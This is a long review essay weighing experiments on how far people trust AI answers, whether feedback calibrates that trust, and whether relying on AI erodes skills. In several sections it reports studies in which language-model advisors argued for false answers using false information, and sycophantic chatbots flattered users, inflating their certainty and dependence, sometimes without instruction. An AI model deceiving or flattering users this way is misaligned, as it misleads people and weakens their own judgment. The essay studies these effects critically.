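This is positive when *p* is greater than 15 ÷ (25 + 15), or 37.5%. An AI that was right 95% of the time would add 23 points. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and people still did about 5 points better with it than without it.

The calculation assumes that the gain of 25 points and the loss of 15 don't depend on the AI's accuracy, but both would probably grow if people trusted the AI more, because they would consult it more and check it less. In the extreme case, someone who copies every answer is exactly as accurate as the AI, so they benefit whenever the AI is more accurate than they would be alone. For the average participant, that means an AI that is right more than 45.8% of the time.

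People who do well alone have more to lose from wrong AI answers. Among those who got rewards and feedback in the third study, the AI added 16.8 points when it was right and took away 18.7 when it was wrong, so it would need to be right about 53% of the time to help. These thresholds are all low for a current chatbot answering short puzzles. They may be harder to reach on questions that AI handles badly, and they don't account for some errors being much worse than others.

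Marcoccia and colleagues reply that their AI was almost always wrong, so deferring to it cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This reply is weak because whether deferring was sensible depends on the evidence participants had, and they did not know that the AI was unreliable. When the researchers tried the same questions on three leading chatbots, the chatbots often answered correctly, except on the question about which vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Someone used to those chatbots therefore had some reason to trust the answers. Participants in the video experiment had a better reason, since their assistant had just been right more than 90% of the time for two rounds. Møller and colleagues attribute their results to the trust people had built up in those rounds.

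Planted errors may also be unusually convincing. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers that people already find tempting, and Møller and colleagues instructed their assistant to be confident and specific and never to hedge. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found far less harm among teams that answered questions with AI help. The AI misled these teams on only 1.7% of the questions they had initially got right, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from it. The 1.7% is not directly comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80%, because it is a share of the questions teams first got right, not of the wrong answers they received. But it suggests that people can work with an AI without often giving up correct answers.

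When an AI is fairly accurate, people can make more errors by rejecting its right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants rejected about 28% of its right answers and 39% of its wrong ones, so they were poor at telling the two apart. They were right about 64% of the time in the end, and would have done better by following the AI every time. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes fact-checkers who sometimes overrode an AI that was 95% confident, and who did worse than the AI would have done alone.

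It is therefore often reasonable to accept most of what a good chatbot says. Confidence in a reliable source is also sensible, but Shaw and Nave's participants were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, on puzzles they could have checked. Some of their errors were avoidable, since people given rewards and feedback caught more than twice as many of the chatbot's mistakes. People who feel sure of a wrong answer also have little reason to check it or to warn anyone they pass it on to.

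The fall in "I don't know" responses is harder to interpret. It does not by itself show bad judgment, because participants who thought the AI was probably right had a reason to answer. But it does mean people lost a protection they had when working alone, since someone who admits to not knowing may ask somebody else or put off a decision. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the fall would be as large with an AI that is usually right. If it would, the damage would be greatest on the questions AI is worst at, which people would otherwise have declined to answer.

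Nave, quoted by Wharton Executive Education (2026), wants AI to help people when it is right and do no harm when it is wrong. Designers have tried to approach this demanding standard by, for example, showing users how uncertain an answer is.

### Is cognitive surrender different from automation bias?

Shaw and Nave present cognitive surrender, in which people let an AI's answer replace their own thinking, as something new. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave add AI reasoning outside the brain as System 3. In their theory, people who offload a task to AI without surrendering keep judging the result. Shaw and Nave see automation bias as particular errors, such as following a wrong instruction, and surrender as a broader disposition to stop deliberating.

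Their experiments do not measure this difference. They counted a case as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, and as offloading whenever someone rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle. By this count, 73.2% of cases across the studies were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. However, the surrender count would include someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot give the same answer, or someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

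Shaw and Nave counted errors very similar to the commission errors that Skitka's students made. People make such errors for different reasons, and "surrender" describes only those who don't check the answer. The puzzle experiments can't show how many participants didn't check. Researchers could find out by recording how long people spend on a puzzle before they open the chatbot, or by asking them afterwards to explain the answer.

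Unlike a cockpit aid, a chatbot gives reasons, and a fluent explanation might stop people from thinking when a bare instruction would not. But Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained every answer, so they had no group without explanations for comparison.

Published criticism is scarce so far. In a commentary written with help from Claude, Shimabukuro (2026) objects that Shaw and Nave assert that what they describe differs from automation bias without showing that their theory predicts different behaviour. Shimabukuro also points out that people rarely ask chatbots about puzzles designed to produce a wrong first answer. Shaw and Nave agree that researchers should test other kinds of reasoning. Their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, is a preprint, and in May 2026 its page on Sciety, a site that collects reviews of preprints, listed no reviews.

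The finding that wrong answers from AI make people less accurate looks solid. Shaw and Nave found it in all three studies and again in a small online sample, and the other two teams found it with different tasks and AI models. No independent team appears to have repeated the puzzle experiments. A repeat that also asked people for their own answer before they saw the chatbot's answer would show how many people the chatbot misled.

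## Can people learn when to trust an AI?

People can learn that an AI is unreliable if someone tells them soon after each answer whether it was right. The best evidence comes from four preregistered experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which Cameron Jones and colleagues varied how often an assistant was right. They asked people for their own answers first, so unlike Shaw and Nave, they could count how many people gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's. They did not test whether people later performed worse without AI or became more willing to believe other sources.

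### Five conversations with an assistant

Participants began by answering 30 questions with two options each, mostly about physics and probability, and said how confident they were in each answer. For example, they had to decide whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother, and whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). On average, they got about half of the questions right, which is no better than guessing.

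They then exchanged text messages with an "advisor" about five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, and gave a final answer. The advisor was a language model told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, using false information if necessary. On the first four questions, one group's advisor always argued for the correct answer, another group's did so half the time, and a third group's never did. In every group, the advisor agreed with the participant's original answer on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two. On the fifth question it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. The researchers warned participants that the advisor might be wrong.

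In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students at an American university learned the correct answer after each conversation. Their fifth question was one they had been very unsure about. Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and some of them talked with the assistant as before. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

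| | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, student unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, student unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, student sure and correct | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, student sure and correct | 38% | – | 48% |

When students got feedback, they relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Even with feedback, most of the unsure students followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row.

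These students had good reason to trust the assistant, since it had given four right answers. But they then accepted a wrong one and gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, so the 67% should not be read as a success.

Other students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. Across all conditions, 17% of them switched on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, so the arguments helped persuade people. Feedback also affected trust in the hints. After four right hints, 25% of students followed the next one, compared with 6% after four wrong hints. Jones and colleagues therefore think students may have learned how often the assistant's answers were right, without forming a bond with it.

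### What feedback teaches, and what it doesn't

The feedback changed how readily people trusted the assistant in general more than it improved their ability to tell its true answers from its false ones. Kubsch uses the signal detection terms "criterion" for the first and "sensitivity" for the second. On the fifth question in Experiment 1, students accepted 82% of the assistant's false answers and 76% of its true ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Shaw and Nave's participants got better at telling right answers from wrong when they received feedback and rewards, but they were solving puzzles they could check in their heads.

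People were better at resisting false answers when they were already sure of the true one. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that when participants had been 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a false answer. When participants had been 90% confident, the estimated gap was about 17 points. This offers little protection, because people mostly consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of.

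Students without feedback noticed some errors but did not trust the assistant less because of them. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Yet by the fifth conversation, those who had heard only false answers were about as easy to persuade as those who had heard only true ones. Perhaps students who rejected false answers felt sure enough to keep their own but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

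Trust also started high. In Experiment 4, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer, before it had any record. In Experiment 1, among students who disagreed with an assistant that was right half the time, the share who switched to its answer fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in an AI rather than gain it. This seems right about where people begin, but a good record can still add to their trust. In Experiment 3, 67% of students who learned that the assistant had been right four times followed it, compared with 38% of students who had heard the same correct answers without being told they were correct.

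Feedback outside the laboratory is rarely this good. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice may wait years for the result, and even then can't tell how much the advice contributed. On the other hand, these assistants were trying to mislead people, which ordinary chatbots seldom do. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, and might have argued back more if they had.

### Are people better at judging human advisers?

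Psychologists had earlier found that people can sometimes judge a human adviser without feedback. In a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in 2000, participants guessed the years of historical events and received advice in the form of an estimate and a range. An adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 obviously knows little about it, and one who gives a range of several centuries probably doesn't know much either. Pescetelli and Yeung found in 2021 that people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This works reasonably well for people who are usually right, because competent advisers agree with them more often than incompetent ones do.

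Jones and colleagues deliberately removed that clue. Their participants had been wrong about half of the first four questions, and good and bad assistants agreed with them equally often. An assistant also can't give an absurd estimate when a question has only two options. The experiments therefore show that people struggle to judge an AI without feedback when their own knowledge is a poor guide. A historian who asks a chatbot about the period she studies may do better.

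Experiment 4 compared AI and human advisers. Of 386 adults recruited online, some discussed the questions with GPT-5 and others with another participant, whom the researchers had told which answer to defend. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Overall, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. On the fifth question, 90% followed an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, with no detectable difference between them. So, contrary to what older research suggested, people adjusted their trust in the AI but not in other people.

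However, the human advisers knew no more than the people they were advising, and their typical message was about a quarter as long as the AI's. When defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One wrote that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Explanations like this may have led people to distrust correct answers. The researchers did not tell people whether their adviser was a human or an AI, so people weren't simply choosing a machine over a human. Most people with the AI did guess that it was one, while those with a human adviser were split about evenly. The comparison shows that GPT-5 argued better than an untrained stranger, but it didn't test whether people would trust GPT-5 over an expert such as their doctor.

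### The cues people use when they cannot check

People can use the type of question as a rough guide. In *A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), 102 Colombian students read 30 imaginary situations in which they needed guidance and moved a slider towards an AI or a human adviser. They leaned towards the AI for factual questions and towards people for social ones. This is a sensible rule, though the choices were hypothetical and it doesn't help people decide which factual answers to doubt. People often judge that by how the answer reads.

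**Confident wording and length.** In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three older models, including GPT-3.5, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They measured how well people told right answers from wrong by calculating how often a person would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People who read the models' normal explanations scored about 59–60%, while the models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 75–78%. Those probabilities contained information about likely errors that readers did not get from the text.

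The researchers then rewrote the explanations for 179 of the participants. Some began with "I am sure" and others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's own probability. The explanations were long, short, or left out entirely, so that some participants saw only the answer and the statement of certainty. People had more confidence in answers with surer wording or longer explanations. But the extra text did not help them find the errors, as they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. It is reasonable to take the wording into account. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability, people were better at judging the answers. Length is a worse guide, since a model can explain a wrong answer at length as easily as it can explain it briefly.

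**Conversational tone.** The experiment McVerry described, in which 477 people received false health information, also offers an explanation of why a chatty style is persuasive. Liao and Sundar found in *Chat but Verify* that the style kept people from thinking of the chatbot as a mechanical thing that cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. That view is a poor reason to doubt a claim about chemotherapy, but it may make someone hesitate, and a friendly tone removes that hesitation without providing any evidence that the claim is true.

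In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested the effect of a chatbot's tone. They gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror, along with the chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. For about half of the people, the chatbot rewrote the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" When the answers were wrong, people agreed with the warm chatbot more often than with the neutral one, even though they could search the web using a button on the page.

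**Agreement with the user.** Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The chatbot had instructions to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Compared with people whose chatbot criticised them, those whose chatbot took their side:

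- rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, a difference of 25%;
- were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship;
- trusted the chatbot's competence 8% more and its morality 9% more;
- were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

A separate experiment, in which 804 people read about an imaginary conflict, had similar results. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants. Participants described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one. But the experiments compared a chatbot that always sides with people to one that always criticises them, so they don't show how either differs from a balanced adviser. Some of the gap in trust may come from people disliking the critical chatbot.

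*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with political topics in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to a chatbot about gun control or, in a control group, about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. Yet people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The third experiment tested one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts mainly changed people's attitudes, while the validation mainly made the conversation enjoyable.

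People can recognise flattery if someone asks them to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than others by more than two standard deviations, a very large difference for a psychology experiment. Knowing when to trust a chatbot still seems to be difficult because an agreeable answer also looks like a correct one. If a friend thinks a problem through and reaches your conclusion, that is some evidence that you are right. A chatbot that adapts to its user would have agreed either way, so its agreement is not evidence. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants trusted advisers who agreed with them. That rule fails with a sycophantic AI, even for people who are usually right.

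Ordinary chatbots may have this effect without special instructions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The default version of GPT inflated their confidence and made them less likely to find the rule, about as much as an explicitly sycophantic version did. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues recorded, people who disagreed with the AI had about 2.5 times the odds of adopting its answer if its first message flattered them. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, though, so the AI may have been more likely to flatter people who were already wavering.

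### Which users resist better?

In every experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who were more confident in their original answer were harder to persuade, but confidence mainly protected those who were right. As it rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated share who gave way fell from 82% to 60% among people with a correct answer, and from 83% to 77% among those with a wrong one. Thinking of oneself as knowledgeable may not offer the same protection. Students who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability got more of the original questions right but were no better at resisting the AI.

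Students who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were persuaded a little less often, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the trait. This fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people who did better on an intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, though being able to think hard is different from enjoying it. Both advantages are only tendencies. In Experiment 3, the assistant's record made a difference of 46 points among people who received feedback.

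Studies also partly agree about trust. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and Yazan and colleagues found that trust in chatbots influenced whether people checked an answer. Some participants checked everything, including correct answers, and others never checked. People who knew more about chatbots and AI got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust and knowledge after the task, so catching the chatbot in a mistake may have lowered the trust that participants reported.

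Researchers have not found a group of users who resist sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues looked at age, gender, personality, attitudes to AI and how much people used it, and none of these significantly changed its effect. One possible reason is that a dispute with a flatmate has no correct answer, so careful thinking helps people less than it does with a physics question.

The evidence on individual differences is patchy because research teams have used different traits, tasks and measures, and few have repeated each other's tests. It gives some support to the idea that a willingness to think and a moderate level of trust in AI protect people from factual errors, but it's too weak to identify any group of users as safe.

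### What happens when AI makes fewer mistakes?

As AI becomes more accurate, people's overall trust in it can come closer to matching its accuracy even if they learn nothing. Suppose someone accepts 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, this person trusts it far too much and accepts 27 wrong answers in every hundred questions. If a new version is right 90% of the time, the same rate of acceptance matches its accuracy, and the person accepts only nine wrong answers per hundred. The person is much better off, but still accepts 90% of the chatbot's errors.

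When a chatbot makes fewer errors, users also have fewer chances to learn what its errors look like. Someone who asks 1,000 questions and checks one answer in ten would find about 30 mistakes if the chatbot were right 70% of the time. If it were right 99% of the time, they would find one on average, and the chance of finding none would be more than a third (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). With so few examples, a user can hardly discover that the chatbot is worse at legal citations than at cooking, for example.

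The remaining errors may be harder to spot too. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions from a collection that AI models had previously answered badly, but found that current models could answer most of them. They kept one question and wrote five more on which sources conflict or meet only some of the question's conditions. The one they kept was about which investment firm had committed five billion dollars to a fund for India in 2025, although none had. Investments by the wrong kind of company or from the wrong year misled models. A user can catch a mistake like this only by opening the sources and comparing every detail with the question.

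Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to accept an AI assistant's mistake if it has been reliable before. In Experiment 1, 96% of students who had seen the assistant give four right answers accepted a false one on a question they were unsure about, compared with 71% of students whose assistant had been right half the time. These groups had only 24 and 21 people, but the 67% figure from Experiment 3 is consistent with this. Pilots and plant operators also monitor a machine less closely when it is reliable.

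As with older automation, users are still usually better off with the more accurate system, unless its rare errors are very harmful. However, five short conversations are weak evidence about months of use. A better test would give one group a chatbot that errs on one answer in 20 and another group one that errs on one in 200, then count how many planted errors each group caught over several weeks. Researchers do not appear to have done this yet.

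## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgment?

People often do worse at a task right after they lose access to an AI that was helping them with it, and students who let AI do their exercises tend to learn less than classmates who do the exercises themselves. The evidence that people lose skills they already had is much weaker.

People may do badly without AI because a skill has faded, because they are making less effort that day, or because they never learned the skill. These problems are easy to confuse because each leads to a low score. A faded skill takes practice to restore, whereas someone who made little effort one day may do fine the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls telling temporary disruption from lasting effects a key challenge for policymakers, and notes that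 little research has followed AI users over time.

### A month of checking the news with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people in the United States and Britain for four weeks to see whether a chatbot would teach them to spot false news. Participants did sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, they first judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake (two were fake). They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

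Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21.3 percentage points on average. But on the tests that followed the conversations, people were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. The paper's abstract gives these figures as percentages, although the analysis shows that they are percentage points. A fall from 70% to 54.7%, for example, would be 15.3 points, or 22% in relative terms. MIT News, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, gets the unit right but mistakenly describes the decline as relative to before the study started, rather than to the test people took after talking to the chatbot in week 0.

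The decline is too large to put down to chance variation in people's answers, but it's hard to know whether AI caused it. As Rani and colleagues acknowledge, the study had no comparison group that judged the news for a month without AI. People may have been bored by the third session, or the new items in week 4 may have been harder. The researchers had only 49 items for the whole study, so a few unusually convincing fakes could have made a difference. With four items in a test, a single answer changes a person's score by 25 points, and the whole decline comes to about six extra wrong answers for every ten people.

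The test people took before talking to the chatbot in week 4 is the better measure of lasting skill. They had already had two sessions with the chatbot, and there had been two weeks for any short-lived effect to wear off. Accuracy on this test was 6.8 points lower than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop after the conversations came at least partly from short-term dependency or mental fatigue, and that people partly recovered between sessions. Fatigue alone could explain the larger drop only if people tired more easily each session, because they also took the week 0 test at the end of a session.

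This contrast between the two tests is also uncertain. The margin of error for the test before the AI runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so it includes a decline as large as the one on the other test. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, and a rough calculation from the published margins suggests that this difference could easily be due to chance. The results therefore don't show whether people lost a skill or kept it. They do give some reason to doubt that the chatbot taught people much, since successful teaching should have raised accuracy.

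Nearly all of the decline after the conversations came from fake items. Accuracy on those fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. This suggests that people became worse at telling the two apart, since a greater tendency to call everything real should also have raised accuracy on real items. The evidence is weak, though, because each test had only two fake items.

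Rani and colleagues also used a language model to label the conversations for 21 strategies the chatbot might use, such as asking a guiding question or giving away the answer at the start. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions did better on fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). Valdemar Danry, quoted by MIT News, concludes that AIs that "tell" foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at helping people learn to judge for themselves.

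That may be right, but this study is weak evidence for it. The researchers did not assign people to a chatbot that tells or one that asks. Guiding questions correlated most strongly (0.46) with accuracy on the tests *before* the conversations, and people took the first of those tests before they had used the chatbot at all. People who were already good at spotting fakes may have given fuller answers, which led the chatbot to ask more questions. But people whose chatbot asked how confident they were tended to do worse alone afterwards (a correlation of −0.42). The study looked at many strategies and several tests, so some of these correlations are probably flukes.

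The participants' own accounts are hard to use as evidence too. The researchers classed 27% of participants as "progressive learners", who came to believe that the AI was teaching them, and 21% as becoming dependent on it. But they quote the same two remarks from one participant to illustrate both the dependent group and a group that grew more sceptical.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a better test. Researchers would randomly assign some people to check claims with AI, some to check similar claims without it, and some to do an unrelated activity. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. If the AI group did worse than the people who had practised alone, that would show only that practising with AI was less effective. If they also did worse than the people who hadn't practised at all, it would be more likely that using AI had harmed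 their judgment. Even then, researchers would need comparable tests from before and after to show that anyone had lost a skill.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) randomly assigned 1,222 Americans across three experiments to work with or without AI. Two experiments used fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

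The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem and faced no penalty for wrong answers. The table shows the results for those last three problems.

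| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: fractions, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3: reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

(The numbers of people are those left after exclusions. The difference in skipping in Experiment 2 could be due to chance.)

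Experiment 1 exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could solve three without knowing how to do fractions. As a result, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 people with it. In Experiment 2, they instead used a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6.

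Lost skill is an unlikely explanation, because adults do not forget fractions in ten minutes. Some people were clearly making less effort, because they skipped problems they could have attempted without penalty. But even if they would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, that would explain only about half of the gap in correct answers. Some of the rest may come from careless work, and some from missed practice, since the people without AI had just worked through a dozen fraction problems and seen the solution whenever they got one wrong. Missed practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading experiment, where the people without AI had done only five problems.

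Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary work starts to feel like a chore. They also suggest that people who rarely work without AI don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments did not test either explanation.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In Experiment 2, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done equally well on the first test, but it had only three easy problems, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less all along. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did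 worse once it was gone, but their progress was more closely related to how much reasoning they had still done themselves than to how often they had asked.

These experiments are good evidence that AI can make people do worse on the next few problems. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so we don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Participants were also paid the same however well they did, and Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest that people try harder when they are rewarded for correct answers. The effect doesn't appear in every task. Trattner cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people make a series of decisions, and the researchers found neither harm nor benefit once the AI was gone.

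### Skills that students never acquire

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports the best-known classroom experiment, which involved nearly a thousand students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they came from about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey and had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version whose instructions were meant to protect learning, and some without AI.

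During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot got grades 48% higher than the group without AI, but when they later worked alone, their grades were 17% lower than that group's. Students with the protective version got practice grades 127% higher, and most of the later harm disappeared. These are relative changes, not percentage points. High practice grades did not reliably show how much students had learned. The students with the ordinary chatbot learned less from the sessions than their classmates without AI, but they had not necessarily become worse at maths than they were before.

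Researchers have found similar patterns over longer periods, but the cause is less certain. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. Students chose when to start, so the estimates depend on assumptions about how they would have scored without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of answers on a commercial maths platform from the nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that AI can easily solve with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that students spent less time on problems and learned less.

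Adults learning something new can have the same difficulty. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin that Trattner also cites, programmers who had access to AI while learning an unfamiliar software library ended up with a weaker command of the library than those without it.

AI can also help people do better on their own. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised maths with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. The difference in improvement between those with ChatGPT's help and those with tutors' help could be due to chance. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Trattner mentions, people recommended exercises with advice from an AI. They did better on their own afterwards if the AI had contrasted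 its choice with another option than if it had only given reasons for its choice.

Something similar may happen in medical training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with an AI aid scored better on quality measures in their later endoscopies than those who had trained without one. But the comparison used past records of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

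The maths results, together with those for Bastani's protective chatbot, suggest that AI harms learning when it does an exercise for students and can help when it explains one. Students have an incentive to let AI do the exercise, and ordinary chatbots will usually do it.

### Do experienced doctors lose skills?

Doctors are a better test of lost skill than students because they already know how to do the job. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps (growths in the bowel). The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. The centres still did some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months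 after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. Working without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% in relative terms.

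The study had no comparison centres without AI, so a change in patients or season might explain some of the fall. The researchers adjusted for known differences between patients, but Zhou thinks others probably remained. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. Doctors found cancer in 0.8% of examinations before and 1.2% after, a difference that could be due to chance, so the data don't support MIT News's statement that they became worse at detecting cancer. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

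Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since reported a larger study from Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

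| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases, and so no sign that doctors had lost or gained skill. An earlier three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced.

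The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp and searched less actively without it. That would be closer to reduced effort than to lost skill, though the consequences for a patient whose adenoma is missed would be the same.

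The Norwegian study is a limited test, however, because AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps. They may never have relied on it much, in which case they were unlikely to lose skill by using it. Several of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, when they had had up to two years of extra practice, which could also hide a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one, which is very little support for a claim that many people now treat as settled.

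### Essays, brain recordings and surveys

Much of the public discussion has been about *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues. They asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without any tools. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that these people's brain activity did not fully recover, an effect they called "cognitive debt".

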